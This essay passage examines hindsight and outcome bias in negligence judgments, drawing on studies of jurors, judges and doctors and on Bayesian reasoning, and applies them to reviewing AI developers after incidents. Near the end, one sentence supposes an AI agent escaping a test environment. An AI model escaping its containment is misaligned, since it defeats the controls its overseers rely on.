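This experiment doesn't separate the two biases. An anesthesiologist who read about a permanent injury may have decided it had been likely, or may have judged the care more harshly without changing any estimate of the risk. Either way, the doctor under review gets a worse verdict. Because the patient came to harm in both versions, the study shows that severity alone can change a verdict. That is worrying for AI incidents, where the same fault might cause an hour's disruption or a disaster, depending on who is using the system.

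*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a similar experiment from June 2023, in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored decisions in six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient performance, the average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Most of the supervisors' feedback was about the trainee's process. A review can therefore discuss mostly process and still reach a verdict that depends on the outcome.

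Adding a second reviewer may not reduce outcome bias much. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes a talk by Cheney about a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same malpractice files. The pairs agreed fairly well on cases of permanent injury but only slightly on cases of temporary injury. They may have agreed more on the permanent injuries simply because all reviewers tend to find fault in such cases. Two outside evaluators who both condemn an AI developer's release after a disaster could agree for the same reason.

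### Does the unlucky driver deserve more blame?

Some philosophers think that outcomes can properly affect how much blame a person deserves. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery describe two people, Sally and John, who drink the same amount and then drive home. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John gets home without incident. If Sally deserves more blame than John, her blame depends partly on something she didn't control, which philosophers call moral luck.

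Criminal law seems to accept moral luck. As Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) notes, the law treats a drunk driver who kills someone much more harshly than an equally drunk driver who gets home. If Sally and John both drive drunk and only Sally kills a child, they have also plainly done different things. Most of us would think less of Sally if she felt no worse about the evening than John did.

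The main argument against moral luck is that people are responsible only for what they control. Sally and John controlled whether they drove drunk, but not where a child would be. Opponents of moral luck can also explain why Sally seems worse. We rarely know how careless a real driver was, and drivers who hit people are, on average, more careless than drivers who don't, so blaming them more is a sensible habit. That habit may persist even in a story where both drivers are equally careless.

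Defenders can reply that this argument may leave little blame for anyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that people also don't choose their circumstances or the character they start with. If luck in the result cancels blame, luck in these things should too. Some philosophers accept much of this. Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, discusses a woman who grew up in a family of thieves, became a thief herself and steals a neighbor's wallet. In Levy's view, she controls the theft but isn't responsible for it, because the character that determined what she would do was a matter of luck.

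A reviewer can avoid most of this dispute, which is about what a person deserves, by asking only whether the decision was reasonable. Even if moral luck is real, it does not justify outcome bias, because someone who believes that Sally deserves more blame for killing a child can still agree that her decision to drive was exactly as bad as John's.

Levy compares two drivers. One who speeds around a blind corner on a quiet street and hits a cyclist is unlucky, because slightly different timing would usually have prevented the crash. One who speeds down the main street during a parade and hits someone isn't unlucky, because that was the likely result. Neither controlled exactly whom they hit, so Levy concludes that lack of control isn't enough to make a result a matter of luck. Robert Hartman, who defends moral luck, disagrees and thinks the puzzle of moral luck is only about control. Whoever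 is right, a developer that blames bad luck for a harm has to show that the harm was unlikely when it made the decision.

Blame is also separate from the duty to compensate. Sally owes the child's family compensation and John owes nothing, because his driving harmed nobody, but one can still blame them equally. The loss has to fall on someone, and it is fairer for a careless driver to bear it than for the victim's family. Similarly, two developers could make equally careless releases and owe very different sums. Florida's suit against OpenAI asks for both damages and civil penalties. Damages should grow with the harm, because they compensate for it. It is less clear whether penalties should too, because they are closer to punishment.

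### From outcome to blame

Kneer and Machery also tested a psychological explanation of why people blame the unlucky person more. On their account, learning that a harm occurred makes people think it was more probable. They therefore think the person was negligent in not noticing the risk, and blame them more. Only the first step, which is hindsight bias, is an error, and the rest of the reasoning is sensible.

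In one experiment, 566 people read about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filled bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Some read that she came back to find him drowned, and others that he was standing where she had left him. Those who read that he drowned put the probability of an accident at 58.8% on average, compared with 47.4% for the others. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have thought an accident likely, but they didn't think she had actually known or believed any more about the danger. A negligence case against a developer also depends on what the developer should have foreseen.

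A second scenario is closer to a release decision. A toymaker buys paint from a company that has had problems with lead, believes the company has fixed them, and doesn't test the paint. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint is safe. People blamed the toymaker more when children died, with an effect of 0.33. Once Kneer and Machery allowed for differences in perceived probability and negligence, the effect on blame was no longer significant.

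When people read both versions side by side, 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 83% blamed the two toymakers equally. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck hardly arises, because most people don't blame the unlucky person more when they can compare the cases. That conclusion goes too far, since a survey can't show what Sally deserves. But the results do suggest that most people would regard their own outcome bias about blame as a mistake if they could see it. This result fits poorly with the views that Aiyer and colleagues recorded, perhaps because their participants had nothing to compare.

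But even when people compared the cases side by side, only 64% thought the two mothers deserved the same punishment, and only 55% thought the toymakers did. People apparently believe that punishment should depend partly on the result, so they aren't making a mistake by their own standards when they let the outcome affect it.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń extended the account with ten preregistered experiments involving 2,043 people. In the main scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she spends the money on new kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and two children. People who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, and rated the farmer more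 negligent and blameworthy, than people who read that the river stayed low.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways to shrink the gap between the two versions. The table gives the effect of the outcome (*d*) in the ordinary experiment and after each change.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on blame | Effect on deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People judge both farmers side by side | 0.70 → 0.49 | 1.18 → 0.63 |
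| People estimate the risk before they learn the outcome | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 |
| People read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 |
| An expert witness puts the chance of a flood at 5% | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 |

They repeated the experiment with a second scenario, about a man who speeds through a usually deserted intersection. When they combined both sets of results, reading both endings and hearing the expert each significantly reduced the effects on perceived probability, negligence and blame. Estimating the risk first did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence or blame, which gives some reason to doubt that an early estimate will protect a reviewer. A developer's own records differ from such an estimate because they show the reviewer what somebody else thought before the outcome.

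The statistical analysis is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because people rated probability and negligence after learning the outcome. Some may have decided to blame the farmer first and then chosen a probability to match. The expert experiment is better evidence because the researchers themselves varied the information about probability. If outcomes affected blame only through judged probability, the expert's figure should have removed the gap in blame. It removed about half the gap in the flood scenario, and in the intersection scenario it reduced the effect only from 0.52 to 0.40.

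One possible defense of the account is that more than half of the people who heard the expert still put the chance of a flood above 5%, so the figure may not have fully determined their estimates. The two groups' ratings of negligence no longer differed significantly, but a gap of 0.28 remained, and with about 85 people in each group the experiment would fail to detect a real difference of that size more than half the time. Some of the remaining blame could therefore come from perceived probability. The same defense might work for the heart case, since people can know the 8% figure and not quite believe it applied to this patient.

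Baron and Hershey's participants rated a gambler's decision at roulette much lower when the gambler lost, even though losing a spin gives no reason to think that a loss was more likely. Outcomes must therefore affect how people rate decisions directly, as well as by changing how likely people think those outcomes were. The size of each effect in a real post-incident review is unknown.

### What the reviewer has to fix

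If Kneer and Machery's account is right, a reviewer should concentrate on estimating how likely the harm looked before the release. Once everyone accepts a sound estimate, their judgments of negligence and blame should show little distortion.

An estimate that deserves this trust is hard to find. The expert in the flood experiment gave a figure that participants had no way to check. A real expert whom a court or regulator hires after an AI incident already knows what happened. If that expert replaces the staff's 1% with 5% in the example of the $20 million test, the release becomes negligent, and hindsight bias may have inflated the expert's figure. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose such experts carefully because the figure has so much influence. A risk estimate that the developer wrote down before the release is less exposed to hindsight bias, although a developer eager to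 launch may have set it too low.

If the account is wrong or only partly right, agreeing on the probability isn't enough. A reviewer could accept the 1%, do the arithmetic correctly and still feel that a release that led to a disaster must have been a bad decision. It would help to have someone who doesn't know the outcome rate the decision. When that is impossible, the reviewer can write out a version in which nothing went wrong and ask whether they would have criticized the same release. In the experiments, that comparison reduced the bias whether or not people had an agreed probability. It could also show that the decision deserved criticism either way.

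## Experiments on negligence verdicts and on correcting them

The experiments described so far asked people how likely an event had been, how good a decision was, or how much blame someone deserved. In a negligence trial, the judge usually instructs jurors to set hindsight aside, so they might resist the biases. Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether they do in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a mock trial in which the verdict depended on the Hand formula.

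### The drawbridge experiment

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to a recording for about half an hour. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. In winter, ice or debris could catch under the bridge, dam the river and flood the banks. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 for the season. A flood would do about $1 million of damage.

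Twenty-five of the students acted as members of a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors. The jurors learned that the city had decided not to hire the operator, and that in the bridge's first winter a barge broke loose, lodged under the bridge with blocks of ice and caused a flood. The owner of a bakery damaged in the flood was suing.

Both groups heard practically the same testimony from the same actors. A meteorologist said the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer's memo had advised the city to consider an operator. In ten years, a dock inspector had never seen a boat break loose in winter. His retired predecessor remembered four or five in 40 years, but couldn't describe any of them.

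Kamin and Rachlinski worked out the Hand formula for the participants. The operator cost a tenth of the damage from a flood, so participants who put the yearly probability of a preventable flood above 10% had to vote to hire the operator or, if they were jurors, to hold the city liable. The rest had to vote against. The judge told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its choice.

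Six of the 25 committee members (24%) voted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (56.9%) found the city liable for not having hired one. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood than the committee members did.

About half of the jurors also heard a warning. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how the events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them again to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. The defense lawyer asked them to imagine a winter without a flood, with a bridge operator sitting uselessly in a booth. The warning made almost no difference. Fourteen of the 25 jurors who heard it found the city liable (56.0%), compared with 15 of the 26 who didn't (57.7%).

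Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge several weaknesses. They did not tell the jurors that the plaintiff had the burden of proof, because the committee had no equivalent rule. In a real trial, a juror who can't decide should find for the defendant, so the omission may have made the gap larger. The participants were students, and they decided without deliberating together.

The probability estimates are also hard to interpret. Committee members who voted for the operator gave an average estimate of 15.9%, and jurors who voted against the city gave an average of 17.8%. Those who voted the other way averaged 7.0% and 6.5%, respectively. Many participants answered exactly 5% or 15%. Some may have decided whether the probability was above or below 10% and then picked a number to match, and some may have chosen the verdict first. Knowing about the flood changed verdicts, but the experiment can't show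 that it did so only by making the flood seem more probable.

The committee's answer may not be the right one either. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate the risk of something that has never happened, so the jurors could have been closer to the truth. They reply that defendants are supposed to be judged by the precautions that looked reasonable beforehand. This reply is good when careful people at the time would have been just as wrong. It is less convincing when the decision-makers were complacent, because the legal test is what a reasonable person would have seen.

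### Later mock juries

Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, asked 297 local residents to judge a therapist with a potentially dangerous patient. Under the California decision *Tarasoff*, a therapist who concludes that a patient may be dangerous has a duty to take steps to protect possible victims. Some residents read that the patient became violent, some that the patient did not, and some read no outcome. Those who read about violence thought it had been more foreseeable and the therapist's precautions less reasonable, and they were more likely to find negligence than either of the other groups. Baron and Hershey's heart case left open whether such a gap comes only from leniency after a good result. Leniency can't fully explain the gap here, because residents who read about violence were also harsher than those who read no outcome.

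Labine and Labine also suggested that hindsight may have influenced a real court decision, in a Michigan case that Peters (1999) retells in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*. A psychiatric patient had shot and killed his mother, and the court concluded that she had been a foreseeable victim. The only recorded sign of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money".

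Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish and deter. They showed people eligible for jury service a videotaped summary of an environmental damage case against a railroad. Half heard nothing about an accident and said whether the railroad should have to repair a hazardous stretch of track. The other half learned that an accident had happened there and said whether the railroad deserved punitive damages. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, report that 33% of the first group and 67% of the second decided against the railroad.

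The two halves answered different questions, so the gap is an uncertain measure of the bias. Punitive damages are meant for reckless or malicious conduct, and track can be worth repairing even if nobody was reckless in leaving it. This difference alone would probably lead fewer people to decide against the railroad after the accident, so the true bias could be larger than 34 points. But people who know about an accident may also want to punish somebody for it, whatever they think of the earlier decision, and that could widen the gap.

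The severity of an injury can also affect findings of liability. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors used evidence of how badly the plaintiff was hurt to decide whether the defendant was liable, though that evidence is supposed to affect only the size of the damages. The Hand formula does count the harm a careful person would have expected, but not the actual severity of the injury.

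### Judges and expert witnesses

Judges seem less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, at least some of the time. Hastie and Viscusi gave the railroad case to experienced trial judges. Of the judges who knew of no accident, 15% favored the repair, and 25% of those who knew of one favored punitive damages. Knowing of the accident multiplied the odds of a decision against the railroad by about 1.9 among judges and about 4.1 among citizens. The mismatch between the two questions can't easily explain this difference, since both groups answered the same two questions.

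In other experiments, judges showed the bias on one question and resisted it on another. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). In one problem, a prisoner sued over his medical care although a court had already dismissed similar claims from him. The trial court dismissed the new case and ordered him to get permission before suing again, and he appealed. Each judge read one of three outcomes, in which the appeals court upheld the order, canceled it or asked for a milder one, and then said which of the three had been the most likely.

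Of the judges who read that the appeals court upheld the order, 81.5% said this had been the most likely result, compared with 40.4% of those who read about a milder order and 27.8% of those who read that the court canceled the order. Judges were also more likely to pick each of the other two results if they had read that it happened. If the judges had ignored the result they read about, the percentages in the three groups who picked that result would have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 172%.

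The same three researchers later gave judges a case in which a police officer outside a rock concert smells what he takes to be burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. One group had to say whether he had good enough grounds ("probable cause") for a warrant to search the trunk, and 23.9% said yes. Another group learned that he had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. They had to decide whether the evidence was admissible, and 27.7% said it was. The difference between the groups was not significant. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three more such experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Knowing what the search had found distorted the judges' estimates of what it was likely to find, but didn't change their rulings.

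The researchers suspected that the intricate law on searches helped, because judges have to work through rules and earlier cases when they might otherwise trust an impression. Judges also know that finding drugs doesn't make a search lawful. People in general may be less disciplined. In *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024), an experiment on vehicle searches, participants were more likely to find probable cause after they learned what the search had found, whether the result was expected or surprising.

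Negligence law gives judges fewer rules to follow. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers, read a case either with or without its outcome. Knowing the outcome did bias their judgments of negligence.

Results for expert witnesses are mixed too. In a study covered by *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*, 235 psychiatrists reviewed cases of patients whom a hospital had released after they talked of suicide or killing. Those who learned that a death followed gave higher estimates of the earlier risk. But they were not significantly more likely to call the treating doctor negligent, which the investigators called "a somewhat reassuring result". Loyalty to fellow doctors might explain this, though the anesthesiologists in Caplan's study also reviewed fellow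 doctors and still judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

What the reviewers had to decide may be a better explanation. The psychiatrists could ask whether the doctor had taken the steps that competent psychiatrists take, and the judges in the BMW case could ask what the law requires for a search. Neither question depends entirely on how probable the bad result was, so a person can overestimate the probability and still give the same verdict. In the drawbridge trial, the verdict depended only on how the estimated probability compared with 10%, so any bias in the estimate directly affected it. This explanation is a guess from a handful of studies. If it is right, it is bad news for AI developers, because a reviewer who has no accepted list of steps to check will have to rely on how likely the harm seems.

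### Which part of the Hand formula matters most

Ordinary people may also give probability more weight than the Hand formula does. Jaeger (2025) reports five experiments in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*. The 1,046 participants read short negligence cases that gave all three of the formula's inputs, then judged whether the defendant had acted unreasonably.

As the formula predicts, participants were harsher when the precaution cost less than the expected harm. But they also became harsher as the expected harm rose, especially when its probability rose, even if the precaution still cost more than the expected harm. This happened with property damage and injuries, with individual and corporate defendants, and even when Jaeger told participants which choice the cost-benefit comparison favored.

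Jaeger connects this with a rival theory of negligence based on Kant's ethics. It holds that imposing a significant risk on people who haven't accepted it is wrong, and that the cost of avoiding the risk matters little or not at all. Participants seem to have combined the two theories.

The finding suggests that hindsight bias does more harm than the formula implies, although Jaeger did not study hindsight and participants read the probability instead of estimating it. In the earlier example of a $20 million round of testing, a reviewer whose estimate rose from 1% to 1.9% would still have to clear the developer under the formula. Jaeger's participants would probably have judged the release more harshly anyway, because they cared most about the probability, which hindsight inflates.

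### Warnings and rewards

Telling people about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, mostly fails to reduce it. Peters describes an experiment in which Fischhoff told participants that people exaggerate how much they would have known and asked them to do everything they could to avoid this, but the bias didn't shrink significantly. Instructions to work harder have been no more effective.

Small payments for accurate answers have not helped either. The psychologist Hal Arkes, whom Peters quotes, expects that "motivated subjects will merely perform the suboptimal behavior with more enthusiasm". If people don't notice how the outcome has changed their view, they can't correct for it just by trying harder. But Peters also reports that Creyer and Ross found less bias when accuracy was important to the participants, apparently because these participants put more effort into the task.

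Some stronger attempts at correction have worked. Stallard and Worthington had a defense lawyer tell mock jurors, in her closing argument, that the plaintiff wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks", the American term for people who criticize a football team's decisions the day after the game. She ended by asking them not to second-guess the defendants. Lowe and Reckers asked members of a jury pool in Phoenix to rate the auditors of a company that had gone bankrupt. Some of these raters first read about ways the company could have stayed solvent, estimated how likely these had been, and added one of their own. The table compares these two experiments, as Peters reports them, with the judge's warning in the drawbridge trial. Higher ratings are more favorable to the auditors.

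| Correction tested | Outcome unknown | Outcome known | Outcome known, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's warning (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 24% chose the precaution | 57.7% found liability | 56.0% found liability |
| Defense lawyer's closing argument (Stallard and Worthington) | 29% found negligence | 57% | 37% |
| Working through other outcomes (Lowe and Reckers) | Auditors rated 4.91 | 2.97 | 4.21 |

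The closing argument removed about 70% of the gap, and working through other outcomes removed about two thirds.

Perhaps the lawyer succeeded where the judge failed because she was more forceful. Peters thinks her appeal to fairness gave jurors a reason to resist the bias, while Stallard and Worthington thought she had reminded them of other possible outcomes. But the two results may differ less than they seem to. With about 25 jurors in each group, Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment had more than a two-in-three chance of missing a real 20-point drop, the size that Stallard and Worthington found. It is good evidence that a judge's warning doesn't eliminate the bias, but only weak evidence that the warning has no effect.

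The closing argument may have produced the drop from 57% to 37% by making jurors more lenient toward every defendant rather than by reducing their hindsight bias. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give the same speech in a case where the defendant had plainly been careless, and check that jurors still found negligence.

### Writing out the alternatives

The methods that reduce hindsight bias most consistently make people consider evidence or explanations for the other possible outcomes. Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who had to list a piece of evidence for each diagnosis before answering showed no significant hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias by asking people whether they could have explained the outcomes that didn't occur, and Davies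 later replicated this.

The drawbridge jurors only had to imagine alternatives. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that some may not have done so, and that the successful experiments required participants to state reasons or list facts. Writing down a reason ensures that participants have thought of one, and it also makes them return to the evidence. A juror can picture a winter without a flood without changing their explanation of the flood that happened. But to write down why a flood was unlikely, the juror has to remember that the river had never risen as high as the new bridge, the kind of fact that people easily overlook when they are explaining why the flood happened.

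The wording of the judge's request may have made things worse. Jurors had to think of ways the event could have "happened differently or not at all". A flood could have happened differently if ice alone had caused it, with no barge, and each additional way for a flood to happen makes a flood seem more likely. The most obvious way to avoid the flood altogether was for an operator to raise the bridge, which is the bakery's whole case against the city. Roese and Vohs found that imagining one specific change that would have prevented an outcome can strengthen the bias. A useful instruction would be narrower, asking the reviewer to suppose that the defendant did exactly the same thing and to write down, from the evidence, why harm might not have followed.

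These comparisons are between experiments with different people and cases. Kamin and Rachlinski had no group that wrote its alternatives down, so they couldn't test their explanation. The method has also failed at least once, when asking people to explain a neutral outcome did not stop them from blaming a victim of sexual assault.

Explaining alternatives can also overcorrect for hindsight bias. Nario and Branscombe found that explaining one alternative eliminated the bias, while explaining several pushed people's estimates below those of participants who had never learned the outcome. A reviewer who lists many reasons why a release might have gone well could end up excusing a careless developer.

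Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that makes jurors write out alternative outcomes before they decide. They cite evidence that detailed verdict forms help jurors understand their instructions, but they did not test whether the form they suggest reduces hindsight bias. Jurors in their experiment filled in a simpler form, which repeated the 10% rule, asked for a probability and then a verdict, and asked for written reasons only on the next page, after the juror had decided. Splitting a verdict into its parts evidently isn't enough to prevent hindsight bias, and people who write their reasons after a verdict are likely to defend it.

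Peters proposes gentler changes to procedure. Judges could explain the burden of proof at the start of a trial, since studies of criminal cases found that jurors who heard it early spent longer discussing it and acquitted more often. Courts could also require unanimous verdicts, because juries that must agree talk longer and correct more of their mistakes. When he wrote, nobody had tested whether either change reduces hindsight bias.

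### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Peters doubts that real jurors are as biased as people in experiments. Jurors know that their verdict will affect somebody's life, hear far more evidence, listen to lawyers on both sides, and have to persuade one another. He concedes that none of these differences is likely to eliminate the bias by itself, but thinks that together they could weaken it a good deal.

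Jurors also have to justify themselves to the judge, to each other and often to friends and family. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expect to answer for a decision think about it in a more complex way, which supports Peters. But the effect depends on their not knowing what the audience wants to hear, because people who know tend to move toward the audience's view. After a widely reported AI disaster, a regulator can usually tell what the public thinks of the developer, so accountability might make the regulator's review harsher without making it more careful.

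Jurors at a trial hear more evidence than participants in an experiment, which can reduce or increase the bias. Participants may rely on the outcome because they have few other facts. But Peters cites findings that extra information increases the bias when it explains the bad outcome and reduces it when it explains other outcomes. Jurors hear both kinds, so the effect depends on which they find more convincing.

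Lawyers play a large role in whether hindsight bias affects a verdict. Peters describes a mock malpractice trial in which jurors at first strongly favored a patient who argued that things would have gone differently "if only" the doctor had ordered a mammogram. In a later version, the defense explained that medical standards did not require a mammogram, and the patient's advantage disappeared. But Peters admits that a good plaintiff's lawyer may be able to preserve or even increase the bias.

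Researchers disagree most sharply about whether deliberation reduces the bias. Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, criticized the railroad research because its participants never discussed the case, and suggested that full trial procedures might compensate for the bias. Hastie and Viscusi agreed that this was a reason for caution, but replied that groups rarely correct a strong individual bias. Peters is more hopeful, although he cites one of the same experiments. By his account, the few studies of groups of three to five people found that discussion reduced hindsight bias slightly. Twelve jurors might do better, as he hopes, but groups also tend to adopt the view that most members held at the start, so discussion could entrench the bias if most jurors arrive with it.

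Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that juries decide few civil cases, because most settle. A settlement depends on what individual lawyers, clients and mediators think a case is worth, and they don't deliberate as a jury does. Many post-incident reviews also lack that kind of deliberation, since they may be the work of one or two investigators.

Peters also examines real juries and finds little sign that they are too hard on defendants. Defendants won 58% of the malpractice cases that an insurer's own consultants had called indefensible. In a different study, anesthesiologists reviewed twelve scenarios based on real trials and disagreed significantly with the verdict in five of them. In four of the five, the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the reviewers thought inappropriate. This evidence is limited because the experts presumably knew that the patient had been harmed, and hindsight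 may have made them too harsh. Overall verdicts also can't rule out hindsight bias, because jurors could have it and still favor doctors if they distrust people who sue. In one survey, four in five Delaware jurors agreed that people are too quick to sue, and jurors in that study were also generally well disposed toward business. Jurors today may not feel that way about AI companies.

Peters's last argument would hold even if the bias were as strong in court as in the laboratory. Most people injured by negligence never sue. A New York study found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, so careless doctors as a group pay for only a fraction of the harm they do. Hindsight bias makes them pay more, and removing it alone could leave them with too little reason to be careful. Peters may be right about deterrence across a whole profession, but a developer that made a reasonable decision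 and lost in court gains nothing when a careless competitor's victims don't sue.

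## When a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision

The jurors in the drawbridge trial had to judge the city without relying on the flood, and Kamin and Rachlinski treated any effect of the flood on the verdict as a mistake. That is reasonable if the jurors heard nearly everything the city's committee heard. But a real reviewer usually knows less about a release than the developer's staff did, so the harm is a clue to what the reviewer can't see.

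### The argument and its arithmetic

Careless releases lead to harm more often than careful ones do. A reviewer who is unsure whether a developer was careless should therefore think carelessness more likely after learning that the release led to harm.

Either premise can fail. If the reviewer already knows everything relevant about the decision, the harm adds no evidence about it. The second premise holds only for care that prevents that kind of harm. As the legal scholar Wittlin explains in *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), some legal rules protect other interests, such as autonomy, so a bad outcome may not be evidence that anyone broke them. For instance, damage done by a model is not evidence that its developer published its safety framework late.

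Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a bad outcome should raise the probability that a decision was careless. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 releases are careless, and that harm follows 10% of the careless releases and 1% of the careful ones. Then 20 careless releases and 8 careful ones end in harm. Since 20 of these 28 were careless, learning that a release ended in harm raises the probability that it was careless from 20% to about 71%.

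Now suppose that harm follows only 1.5% of careless releases. Three of the 200 end in harm, along with the same 8 careful ones. Careless releases account for 3 of the 11 harmful ones, or about 27%, so the harm should hardly change the reviewer's mind.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one careless release for every four careful ones. Then:

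odds of carelessness after the harm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the harm is if the developer was careless than if it was careful. In the first example it is 10 (10% divided by 1%), so the odds that the developer was careless rise from 1:4 to 10:4. In the second it is 1.5, so the odds rise only to 1.5:4. The table shows how the result depends on the ratio and the starting odds.

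| Probability of carelessness before the harm | After harm with a ratio of 1.5 | After harm with a ratio of 10 | After harm with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% | 99% |

In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that negligence is more probable than not. If a reviewer puts the probability of negligence at 20% before considering the harm, the harm alone meets that standard only if it is more than four times as likely with negligence as without it.

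Reviewers of AI incidents have no reliable figures for how often careful and careless developers suffer a given failure. They can sometimes tell whether careless developers suffer it much more often, because that depends on how well precautions work. If an ordinary precaution prevents nearly every failure of some kind, such a failure is strong evidence of carelessness. If engineers barely understand the failure, careful developers may suffer it almost as often as careless ones, so it is weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is weakest for the newest risks, where reviewers also have little other evidence to use.

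The starting rate depends on which group the reviewer compares the developer with, such as every company that releases AI models, only the largest, or only those that release agents. Wittlin discusses the same difficulty for stockbrokers and thinks jurors will have to make rough estimates from their life experience. That may work for driving or stockbroking, but few jurors have any experience of releasing an AI model.

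### Weighing the outcome in court

Wittlin mainly examines how judges should treat an outcome that one side offers as proof of how large a risk was or how well somebody judged it. American courts often call such evidence irrelevant. She argues that it is usually relevant and that its weight is its likelihood ratio.

*Sherrod v. Berry*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988, concerned a fatal police shooting. An officer named Berry had stopped a car whose passenger matched the description of a robber. The two men inside raised their hands only after his third order. Berry testified that the driver, Ronald Sherrod, then moved a hand quickly into his coat as if to reach for a weapon. Berry shot and killed him, and a search found no weapon. The jury knew this and awarded Sherrod's father more than $1.6 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial because it held that the jury should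 not know more than Berry knew when he fired.

Wittlin sides with the judges who dissented. The jury had to decide how Sherrod had moved and whether to believe Berry's account. A man with a gun in his coat is more likely than an unarmed man to move as if he is drawing one, so the missing gun is some evidence that the movement looked more innocent than Berry said. It isn't proof, because unarmed people also make sudden movements, and it would add little if there were a clear video of the shooting. Wittlin also points out that when a private person claims to have killed in self-defense, courts almost always let the jury hear that the victim was unarmed.

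The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a $20 million round of testing, where the staff estimated a 1% chance of disaster and the reviewer estimated 5%. The disaster is five times as probable if the reviewer's figure is right. A reviewer who had given the higher figure a 20% chance of being right, and the lower one 80%, should raise the 20% to about 56% after the disaster.

A bad outcome can be fair evidence of how risky a release was without showing that the staff were careless. Wittlin explains that an outcome counts against people's judgment of a risk only if it tends to show that their estimate was wrong, and if wrong estimates tend to be unreasonable. The second condition is doubtful when the risk is new and competent engineers at other companies would have made the same estimate.

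Knowing the outcome also doesn't help anyone decide how much risk is acceptable. Wittlin imagines a father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6%, and whether he wins or loses has no bearing on whether a prudent person would take that chance. Likewise, once everyone agrees that a release carried a 1% risk of disaster, the disaster that followed is irrelevant to whether the risk was worth taking.

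A more severe outcome can be stronger evidence of a bad decision. An investment adviser who promised safety and lost 40% of a client's money is more likely to have been negligent than one who lost 2%. But the kind of harm can matter more than its severity. A sponge that surgeons leave inside a patient may cause only discomfort, yet it is much better evidence of negligence than a fatal heart attack after the operation, because careful surgical teams almost never leave sponges behind. The kind of failure is probably also the better guide for AI incidents, since their severity may depend mostly on who was using the system. For example, an agent's escape from a test environment is better evidence of negligence if somebody had left a working password in it than if the agent used a method that no researcher had seen before.

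Courts already accept this reasoning in extreme cases. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent, even if the plaintiff can't identify the negligent act. Wittlin treats these as cases in which the likelihood ratio is very high. Few AI incidents are likely to qualify until people know much more about which failures careful developers avoid.

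Scholars disagree about what odds a juror should start with. Some, including the judge Richard Posner, favor even odds between the two sides, which would raise the final 71% in the first example to 91%. Wittlin would start with how common carelessness is among everyone who does the same thing, then raise that figure to account for the harm. Drivers who hit another car while changing lanes are much more likely to have been negligent than drivers who change lanes in general.

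Her method is more accurate, as long as the juror counts the harm only once. A reviewer might start by assuming that 71% of developers whose releases end in disaster were careless. That figure already takes the disaster into account. If the reviewer then multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten because there was a disaster, the probability rises to 96%, and the extra 25 points come only from counting the disaster twice.

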